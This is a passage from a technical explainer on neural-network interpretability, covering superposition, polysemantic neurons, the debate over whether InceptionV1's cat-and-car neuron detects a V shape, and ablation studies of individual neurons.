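Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that tend to occur together and on features that never do. Training tended to give features that occur together directions at right angles or, if there were too few dimensions for that, directions close to each other. It let features that never occur together interfere, mostly by giving them opposing directions. The table shows why this arrangement makes sense. The result also fits the suggestion that cars can share neurons with dogs because the two rarely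 appear together.

### Shared directions and shared neurons

The pentagon shows superposition, but not polysemantic neurons as such. If we rotate all five directions by the same angle, the angles between them stay the same, and so do all the readings and outputs, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O. No activation function acts on the two hidden values separately, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis. The features each hidden unit seems to respond to therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

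Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that its units were neurons in the usual sense:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The experiment used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. For each level of sparsity, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

| Chance that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features |
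|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 neurons for 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons for 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons for 6 features |
| 5% to 8% | None | 5 neurons for 8 features |
| 4% or less | None | A pair of neurons for each feature |

Over a wide range of sparsity, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons coexist in one layer, as they do in vision networks. In the sparsest case, each of the ten features uses a different pair of the five neurons. Every neuron is then shared by four features, even though each feature has a simple code.

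Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this variant. The network only has to copy its input, and the hidden ReLU makes that harder. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive, and the neurons then behave as if they had no ReLU. The results above depend partly on leaving out these biases.

They therefore switched to a task that requires the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Inputs now range from −1 to 1, and a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons per feature. With 40 neurons, it can compute only 20 of the 100 features this way. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 3%, a small group of highly polysemantic neurons handled features of low importance, while the neurons for the most important features remained mostly monosemantic. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly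 polysemantic.

In one arrangement they found, a neuron serves two features unequally. For example, it might have input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the output for A but also adds 4 to the output for B. If A is 0 and B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the output for B and only ¼ to the output for A. A second neuron strongly inhibits the output for B when A would otherwise disturb it, and the final ReLU removes the resulting negative value. The first neuron's contribution is therefore hard to understand without the second.

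Many neurons in this network had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while weaker ones came from a mixture of features. Researchers who look only at top-activating images tend to miss this kind of mixture.

### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain why some features share dimensions and others don't. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

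Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and Scherlis and colleagues set it to 0 if the feature isn't represented. In the pentagon with directions of length 1, the denominator is 1 + 2×0.31² + 2×0.81² = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed this total.

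The best allocation gives capacity to the features for which it reduces the error most. A very important feature gets a full dimension, because even the last bit of that capacity reduces the error more than it would elsewhere. An unimportant feature gets no capacity. Features in between share dimensions, with capacity divided so that a little more would reduce the error equally for each of them.

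Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a small network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. The answer depends on importance and on kurtosis, k, which is high when a feature is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it. Sparse features have high kurtosis, while a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Let λ be the importance at which a feature earns a full dimension. If k is 3 or less, no features share. If k is greater, features share when their importance v satisfies

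2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

With a kurtosis of 9, features share dimensions if their importance is between λ/4 and λ, where λ is the importance needed for a full dimension. A feature with importance λ/2 gets a third of a dimension. With a kurtosis of 21, the range starts at λ/10, so many more features may share dimensions.

This agrees with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where important features tended to keep their own neurons and sparsity increased sharing. Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern with several other activation functions, though some designs produced more polysemanticity than others. All these features were independent by construction, so a neuron that mixes them can safely be called polysemantic, but features in photographs are rarely independent.

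### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Polysemantic neurons can also form when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only cats and cars. A cat adds 0.8 to the first neuron's total and 0.6 to the second's, while a car adds 0.6 to the first and −0.8 to the second. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) are at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1 and there is no superposition. The first neuron still responds to both cats and cars because the features don't line up with the neurons.

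Researchers observe polysemanticity in a neuron's responses, while superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must help represent several features. But finding such a neuron doesn't show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition without reference to neurons, by whether feature directions overlap and whether a single method can still recover each feature's value accurately enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that methods such as sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so their success doesn't prove that superposition is present.

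A privileged basis favors aligning features with individual neurons during training, but this effect may be weak. If two features rarely occur together, a neuron that mixes them seldom causes an error, so training seldom corrects the mixing. Sparsity can therefore encourage polysemantic neurons even when the layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

Sometimes a computation itself calls for a mixture. To multiply two numbers x and y, a network can use the identity

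xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons. Some of these neurons will respond when either x or y is large. A researcher who varies x and y separately may call them polysemantic, while one who thinks of x + y as a feature may call them monosemantic. Image networks can pose the same problem, as the neuron for vertical rails did.

### Accidents of training

Lecomte and colleagues proposed in 2023 that some neurons become polysemantic by accident. As *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises their argument, training starts from random weights, so some neurons happen to respond slightly to two features. Further training can then strengthen both responses, even if the layer has enough neurons to keep the features apart. They supported this with theory and experiments. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the causes they identified were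 noise in the neurons and regularisation that favours sparse activity.

A simple calculation suggests that unrelated features could often end up in the same neuron by accident. Suppose 20 features are each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons. Each of the 190 pairs of features has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about 1.9 shared pairs. The chance of at least one is 87%, even though at least 80 neurons are left unused. Real training doesn't place features independently like this, because they affect each other's weights, but the example shows that spare neurons don't guarantee that each feature gets its own.

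The two accounts imply different outcomes for a wider network. If polysemantic neurons result only from a shortage of neurons, they should disappear once every useful feature can have its own. Accidental ones should become rarer but persist well beyond that point. In the lottery, 1,000 neurons would still give about 0.19 coincidences on average for the same 20 features. This difference is hard to test in a vision network because a wider network may also learn more features.

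### How far does the theory reach?

The toy networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition, which can in turn produce polysemantic neurons. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of the basic results. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

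Their main evidence from an image network is that the share of neurons that are polysemantic grows with depth in InceptionV1. The theory could explain this because features in later layers are sparser, and sparser features should share neurons more. An edge can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, for example, but a floppy ear is rare. Another possible explanation is that people find it harder to name what deeper neurons respond to and therefore classify more of them as polysemantic.

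More recent theory has mostly refined the question of how many features a layer can hold. Shi and colleagues report that the answer depends heavily on how later layers read the features. For a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the number of neurons must grow almost with the square of the number of features active at once. An optimisation procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs far fewer neurons, but an ordinary layer of a vision network applies weights and a ReLU and doesn't run such a search.

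Vision networks also have to compute new features from the ones they store. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more neurons to compute the answers than a layer would need to store them. Estimates based on storage alone may therefore overstate how many features a layer of InceptionV1 can use. Ashour's *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity* applies statistical mechanics and catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden changes, to polysemanticity. It also concerns toy models, so it doesn't show that polysemanticity is inevitable in a trained image classifier.

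These theories don't specify how many features InceptionV1 represents, so nobody can check directly whether it has too few neurons. The car circuit is also inconclusive. Mixed4d has slightly more neurons than mixed4c, so a narrower layer can't explain why the car feature lost its dedicated neuron. But mixed4d could still have too few neurons if it represents many more features than mixed4c, which is plausible because it can combine earlier features in new ways.

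The circuit shows that the network can detect cars separately from dogs before mixing them, but the mixture could come from superposition, poor alignment or an accident. In a rival explanation, recursive generalisation, the seemingly unrelated inputs share a simpler feature, such as a shape, that the network uses for both.

Retraining InceptionV1 from different random weights would help narrow down the possible explanations. If the car feature joined dog neurons in one network and unrelated neurons in the next, the pairing would more likely be an accident. If cars kept ending up with dogs, an accident would be less likely, but the cause could be either that cars and dogs rarely appear together or that they share a feature. Researchers would have to look more closely at what excites the neurons to tell which.

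## Is the cat-and-car neuron a neuron for one shape?

Neuron 4e:55 is the best-known test case for whether seemingly unrelated inputs can share a simpler feature. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In October 2026 one of them, Nick Cammarata, argued that it responds to a V shape found in both cat faces and car fronts. If he is right, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron has a fairly simple response.

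### The case for unrelated features

Olah and colleagues expected readers to wonder whether the neuron responds to something cats and cars have in common. They took its feature visualisations to rule out a subtle shared feature, because the images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. This argument is reasonable, because if the neuron responded only to a shape, the search that constructs these images would be unlikely to add whiskers or shiny metal.

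The argument isn't conclusive, though, because the search adds anything that raises the activation, even slightly. A neuron that depends mainly on a V and only a little on fur could still produce a furry picture. Geirhos and colleagues also found that visualisations largely activate different earlier neurons than photographs do, but they tested only visualisations of output neurons.

The description still became a standard starting point for explaining superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, which explains interpretability research to general readers, quotes it and then introduces superposition to explain the neuron's behavior.

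### The case for a V shape

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argues that he and much of the field misread the best-known evidence for superposition. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi reproduces Cammarata's account of how he arrived at the V. Cammarata had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he first spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show. The answer seemed obvious almost at once. When he is stuck on a neuron, he now asks himself how he would describe it to someone without using groups of nouns. This rules out answers like "cats and cars" and encourages answers about shape or pose.

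Other images support the V-shape interpretation. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Both outlets report that round shapes inhibit the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

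The fox and the train are weaker evidence for a V detector than the pool table and the flames. A fox looks a lot like a cat, and the nose of a train is the front of a vehicle, so a neuron for cats and cars might respond to both without detecting any V. The pool table and the flames have little in common with cats or cars apart from the shape. Inhibition by round shapes is also evidence for a V detector, since a neuron that merely combined cat details with car details would have no obvious reason to be inhibited by roundness in general.

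The dobermann and the snail are much weaker evidence. Neither is a cat or a car, so the neuron should ignore them under the 2020 description too. The dobermann is even a slightly awkward example for Cammarata, because its head is long and wedge-shaped, and one might well have expected a neuron for pointed shapes to respond to it.

The news reports also don't give activations, which would show how strongly the neuron responds to each image. If a cat face produces an activation of 10 and the corner of a pool table produces 9, the V explains most of the response to the cat, but if the pool table produces only 2, most of that response must come from something else. The reports also don't mention the cat legs that were in the original description. Two legs can form a V, but so can many other things in a photograph, and a V in a cat's face doesn't show that the neuron responds to legs for the same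 reason.

On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay. According to Head Topics, the new version makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature underlying both. This claim is more cautious than calling 4e:55 simply a V detector. It allows that fur, whiskers and shiny metal may raise the activation further, which fits the feature visualisations better. It is also harder to test, because a weak response to a plain V no longer counts clearly against it.

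### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's explanation for how such neurons form is recursive generalisation. A neuron first learns one feature. Training then extends its response to something closely related, and that extension can become the starting point for another, much as a branch grows smaller branches. His example is a neuron for text, which developed in three steps:

1. The neuron responded to the letters "iy".
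2. It came to respond to "diy", which contains those letters.
3. It came to respond to "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

The way networks learn makes this kind of growth plausible. When a ReLU neuron is inactive for an input, a small change to its weights leaves its output at 0, so training on that input doesn't change the weights. A neuron that is already slightly active for the input can learn from it. A neuron should therefore tend to gain new responses first to inputs that resemble those it already responds to, at least as the earlier layers represent them. For example, a neuron with positive weights for a V might be slightly active for pointed cat faces and car fronts, then gain weights for whiskers from the cats and for shiny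 metal from the cars.

In this imagined history of 4e:55, both branches keep the feature they started from, since the cat faces and the car fronts each contain a V. The two ends of the "iy" chain share neither those letters nor a meaning. Recursive generalisation can therefore produce a neuron whose inputs all share a feature, or one whose inputs are connected only by the order in which the neuron learned them. By the usual definition, the second kind of neuron is still polysemantic, even though its mixture isn't arbitrary. Cammarata would treat it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings.

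Recursive generalisation predicts that each new response will be similar to one the neuron already has. The rival explanations don't require this similarity. Superposition groups features that rarely occur together, and an accident of training groups them partly at random.

Researchers can check this by saving copies of a network throughout training and recording what a neuron responds to in each copy. Cammarata reports doing something similar. He retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, picked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and saw their responses expand to related features in ways that made sense. This is better evidence than images from the finished network because it includes the intermediate steps.

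But it still depends on what counts as adjacent. Suppose each concept is closely related to 50 others, whether by shape, meaning, spelling or common setting. Three steps could then lead to as many as 50³ = 125,000 concepts, so an observer could probably invent a path between almost any two responses after seeing both. A more convincing test would be to examine a neuron early in training, write down which new responses it is likely to gain, and then check the same neuron later in training.

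### From one neuron to the whole network

Even if the V explains 4e:55 completely, 4e:55 is one neuron out of 5,808. As part of his broader case, Cammarata reports finding more than a hundred of what he calls generalised pose neurons in InceptionV1, each of which detects a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. To his knowledge, nobody had noticed them before. A researcher who thinks in terms of objects might label such a neuron "dogs and cars" and call it polysemantic.

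A hundred neurons would be about 2% of the network, so this finding alone can't explain most of its polysemanticity. It does show how a whole class of neurons could have escaped notice. In an earlier case, Mu and Andreas's program labelled a neuron "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and it turned out to respond to vertical rails. Each pose neuron still needs its own test, because "pose" is a broad word and a dog and a car can face the same way in many photographs.

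Pose neurons could also change the interpretation of the car circuit, in which neuron 4c:447 passes its car feature to several dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, but Cammarata now objects that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the combination of dog neurons. He thinks the circuit is ordinary generalisation and composition, and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit like it.

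If no later neuron recovers the car feature, the original interpretation has a serious problem, because the point of storing a feature in superposition is that the network can use it later. Researchers can look for such a neuron in mixed4e by checking whether any neuron's weights on the dog neurons match the pattern in which the car feature is spread across them. The lack of a second published circuit is weaker evidence, since few people have traced circuits in InceptionV1 by hand.

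Cammarata doesn't attribute all apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalisation. He argues that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who has not yet found a good explanation. His list has five possible reasons:

- The tools for examining the neuron may be too weak.
- The explanation that researchers draw from those tools may be poor.
- The network may have learned badly because of its architecture or training data.
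- The neuron may have branched out through recursive generalisation.
- The network may have put unrelated features in the same neuron through superposition.

The third reason matters for InceptionV1 because almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judges 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer to be easily interpretable. If other researchers agree with these judgments, a shortage of neurons can't by itself explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret, because the new network has no more neurons.

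He also trained versions of the improved network that differ in size by a factor of 300. He found that neurons in the smaller versions respond to broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions have separate neurons for particular kinds. This is a more direct challenge to superposition, because a shortage of neurons seems to lead to coarser categories in his small networks, whereas in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues it led unrelated features to share neurons when those features were sparse.

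Toy networks can also leave out unimportant features, so coarse categories don't always contradict the theory. A small network that never learns to tell a saloon from an estate car represents fewer features. The difference between a broad concept and a mixture again depends on the observer. "Vehicle" sounds like one concept and "cats and cars" like two, but cats and cars become one concept if the observer calls them "pointed things". Cammarata's percentages would be more reliable if people had judged each neuron's interpretability without knowing which architecture it came from.

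### Preliminary figures from language models

The essay's best-known numbers come from language models and are preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. According to Hindustan Times, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

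thezvi warns that the 90% is not a like-for-like improvement on the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project led by Cammarata found interpretable in 2023, though many readers compare the new figures with it. The 90% is for a different model and counts poles instead of neurons. The 70% is for the same model as the 1.7%, but the standards differ. The 2023 project had a language model write explanations and scored how well they predicted each neuron's activations. The new figures depend on a judgment about whether a neuron has one main job, which it can have even if no one can predict its activations accurately.

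The definition of "one job" could change the 70% figure much more than random sampling, which adds an uncertainty of only about four percentage points with 500 neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one is willing to call one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds strongly to Trump himself and more weakly to things such as MAGA hats and people connected with him.

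### Objections and replies

The essay has not been peer reviewed. Some OpenAI employees compared it to the great moments in the history of science, while interpretability specialists were generally more restrained. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* was enthusiastic about what would follow if Cammarata were right, but warned that he "may well not be right".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. Cammarata answers, in effect, that the exact threshold matters less than why things share a neuron. This is fair if the dispute is about arbitrary mixtures, since a neuron with three related meanings may be easy to study. But the answer doesn't justify the percentages, which depend on the threshold more than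 anything else in the essay.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they have found everything. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan for taking over the world when it is active with a neuron for socks. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may not describe what the neuron does when it activates weakly or in rare combinations with other neurons.

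Cammarata replies that explanations become more reliable as researchers understand more of the network. Each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons that feed into it and those that use its output, like crossing answers in a crossword. If 4e:55 detects a V, for instance, it should take input from neurons that detect suitable edges or corners. This check would catch many wrong labels, but a rare second function could still go unnoticed if it makes little difference to the surrounding explanations.

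Newsroom America (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. This criticism seems fair for 4e:55. Many striking examples can suggest a hypothesis, but they can't show how often it is wrong, especially if the person who proposed it also chose the examples.

Goodfire has since published the technical paper that the essay promised. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages in which a neuron was active from random text, with 95% accuracy. This answers part of Potts's criticism because it tests the descriptions on new data. But random text is an easy alternative, like a random photograph when the task is to recognize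 a V. Testing whether a description is precise requires a closer alternative, such as a slightly rounded V.

The paper doesn't settle the case of 4e:55, since it studies only a language model. Its claims are also more cautious than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that the classification can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

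Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argues that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Head Topics also reports the objection that a full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect to form circuits. Cammarata hopes to build up that explanation from single neurons, so the disagreement is mostly about how far the work has progressed. Even a correct label for 4e:55 would not explain how later layers distinguish a cat's V from a car's.

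### Finding a shared description is easy

The most basic problem with the V is that Cammarata proposed it after seeing the images. People are good at finding something that pictures have in common, and photographs contain so many shapes, colours and textures that some will often match by chance.

Suppose an observer looks at nine unrelated photographs and can think of 200 properties that might connect them. If each property occurs independently in half of all photographs, a given property has a 0.5⁹, or 1 in 512, chance of appearing in all nine, and the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 32%. If each property occurs in 70% of photographs, the observer should expect about eight to fit all nine. V shapes are common enough for this to matter, since collars, roofs, branches and table corners can all form one.

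Once the observer commits to a property, they can no longer choose the best of 200 candidates after seeing the images. If the property occurs in half of all photographs and fitted the first nine only by luck, the chance that it will fit the next nine is again only 1 in 512. New images are therefore much more informative than a closer look at the old ones.

The original verdict has a similar weakness. Failing to see a common feature doesn't prove there isn't one, because a network may use concepts people don't readily recognise. A comment on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, which a researcher who knew little thermodynamics would struggle to name. Both the 2020 and the 2026 descriptions of 4e:55 therefore need a test that doesn't depend on whether a pattern looks obvious.

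Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for which such evidence exists. It responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". This is more convincing than the V because the letters are either in the decoded text or not, and an observer can't make them appear by choosing a more flexible description.

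### A fair test of the V

A test of the V has to separate the shape from the objects in which it usually appears. Let V be 1 if a photograph contains a V shape and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be 1 if the photograph contains the details of a cat or a car, such as whiskers or shiny metal, and 0 if it doesn't. A simple model of the neuron's total before the ReLU is

z = b + v·V + d·D

where b is the bias, v is the effect of the shape and d is the effect of the details. The table below shows the activation, max(0, z), for four possible neurons with invented weights.

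| Photograph | Shape only (v=9, d=0, b=−3) | Details only (v=0, d=9, b=−3) | Mainly shape (v=6, d=3, b=−3) | Both needed (v=6, d=6, b=−6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face or car front | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Other V-shaped object | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat or car without a V | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four neurons respond equally to pointed cat faces and car fronts, so more photographs of these can't show which of them 4e:55 resembles. Neither can photographs with no V, cat or car, such as one of a snail's shell. The useful photographs are those of V-shaped objects without cats or cars, and of cats and cars without a V.

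The "both needed" neuron is particularly easy to mistake for a V detector, because every image that activates it contains a V and rounding off the V stops it from responding. But it doesn't respond to a V on anything except a cat or a car, and it would still be polysemantic in the usual sense. The "mainly shape" neuron fits Cammarata's revised claim best, and one could reasonably describe it as a V detector that responds more strongly when the V is on a cat or a car.

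Before measuring any activations, researchers would have to define what counts as a V. They could specify, for example, that two fairly straight edges must meet at the bottom, within a certain range of angles and sizes. They could use the existing images of cats and cars to choose the range, but would then have to keep it fixed. People who don't know the neuron's activations would sort new photographs into the four groups. The V-shaped objects might include funnels, slices of pizza and V-neck jumpers. The cats and cars without a V might include round-faced cats and flat-fronted vans.

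The researchers would also publish their predictions in advance. They might predict that the other V-shaped objects will produce, on average, at least a third of the activation that pointed cat faces and car fronts do, and that cats and cars without a V will produce less than a third. They should report cat faces, cat legs and car fronts separately, since the V could explain the neuron's response to one of them and not the others. They should also record z as well as the activation, since only z can show how strongly a round shape inhibits the neuron.

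Photographs of different objects differ in many ways besides shape, so edited photographs would make the comparison cleaner. A researcher could gradually round off a cat's chin while leaving its fur, eyes and whiskers alone. If the shape matters, z should fall as the chin gets rounder. Plain drawings of a V, like the artificial curves Olah and colleagues used to test curve detectors, would isolate the effect of the shape. Turning the drawing upside down would test whether the neuron also responds to shapes that point upwards, as a cat's ears do.

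The whole test should be repeated with a second collection of photographs, because an explanation of 4e:55 that works only for ImageNet photographs might describe how people photograph cats and cars as much as it describes the neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which is about language models, lists explanations that change with the dataset among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

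Even if the V passes the test, the result needs a baseline, because a determined observer might find a passing description for many mixed neurons. Researchers could create artificial mixtures by pairing neurons with well-understood, unrelated responses and using the higher of the two activations for each photograph. They would show the top images to people who don't know which neurons are artificial, ask them for a single shared feature, and put each answer through the same test. A pass for the V would be strong evidence that 4e:55 responds to one shape if shared features hardly ever pass for the artificial neurons, but not if they pass for a third of them, because the test would then be too easy.

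## Can one neuron play different roles in different circuits?

Suppose the test shows that 4e:55 responds to one shape, a V that appears in both cats and cars. The network still labels cats and cars differently, so later neurons must combine the output of 4e:55 with other evidence to tell them apart. The neuron's contribution then depends on which other neurons are active.

### One output, two roles

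A hypothetical neuron, N, has an activation of 2.0 for both cats and cars. It feeds a car unit and a cat unit in the next layer. The car unit has a weight of 0.4 on N and a bias of −1.0, and the cat unit has a weight of 0.5 on N and a bias of −1.2. In photographs with a car, a wheel neuron adds 0.9 to the car unit's total. In photographs with a cat, a fur neuron adds 0.6 to the cat unit's total. For the table, we assume that N also has an activation of 2.0 for a V-shaped corner of a pool table.

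| Photograph | Car unit's total | Car unit | Cat unit's total | Cat unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | 0 | 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cat asleep on a car | 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pool table | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | 0 | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0 |

N adds 0.8 to the car unit and 1.0 to the cat unit in every row, but it helps to detect a car only when the wheel neuron is active, and a cat only when the fur neuron is active. N is necessary for both, because without it the car unit's total for a car is −0.1 and the cat unit's total for a cat is −0.6, so neither unit responds.

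N is multi-role whether it responds to a V or to an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, because the arithmetic is the same. An edge detector that responds only to edges can have many more roles than N, because circuits for almost every object use its output.

### What happens when researchers remove a neuron?

The most direct way to study a neuron's effects is to ablate it and see what the network gets wrong. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this method to test whether neurons that respond mainly to one category are especially important. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

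s = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the category that excites it most, and μ₂ is its average over all the other categories. A neuron that averages 3 for ships and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The maximum is 1, for a neuron that is active for only one category.

They then set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through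 their most selective neurons may be misleading.

But their index measures selectivity for categories, and they acknowledge that they didn't test selectivity for features. An edge detector that is equally active for all ten categories has an index of 0, even if it responds only to edges. Removing it could also do a lot of damage, because every category depends on edges. This may explain part of the negative correlation, which came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones.

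Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy in each category separately. In one of their networks, an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaging over 365 equally common categories hides such losses, because a 23-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365 ≈ 0.06 points.

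The bed neuron wasn't exceptional. In the network's last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one category when removed. The largest loss was 50 points, for waterfalls, when a neuron that responds to them was removed.

Picking the worst of 365 categories exaggerates the damage from removing a neuron, because each category had only 200 test images and some will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's axes at random and removing one of the new directions instead of a neuron. If the large losses were due to chance, removing random directions should have caused them too. The worst losses from random directions were smaller, which suggests that individual neurons carry information that particular categories need.

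Several of the neurons also had several uses. Removing a wheel neuron from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet did the most damage to categories of wheeled objects. Removing a neuron that responds to trade signs on a white background did the most damage to ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. All three can carry printed lettering, so this may be one response with several uses. The objects otherwise seem unrelated, and a researcher who saw only the list of damaged categories might have called the neuron polysemantic.

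### Small groups of neurons for each category

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this approach to groups of neurons. They studied VGG-16, another convolutional network, trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each category, they removed each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer in turn and ranked the neurons by how much accuracy on that category fell. Accuracy here means telling the category from all the others, so guessing is right 50% of the time. They used training photographs for the ranking, then removed whole groups of neurons and measured the effect on separate photographs.

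The four most important neurons for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 neurons most important for recognising ski resorts made the network almost unable to recognise them, but its accuracy at choosing among all 365 categories fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Across categories, removing the 20 most important neurons for a category reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

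The 365 lists of 20 neurons must overlap, because they have 7,300 places for only 512 neurons. Each neuron appears on about 14 lists on average. This average alone doesn't show that each neuron has 14 uses, since every ranking has a top 20 even if some of those neurons hardly matter. But in this layer, the neurons most often in a top four also matched a single concept, such as snow, better than neurons that mattered to one category or none. This is better evidence for sharing, as one would expect this pattern if the network reuses its best detectors.

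*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some neurons matter for most categories, some matter only for specific ones, and removing others makes no difference.

### What ablation misses

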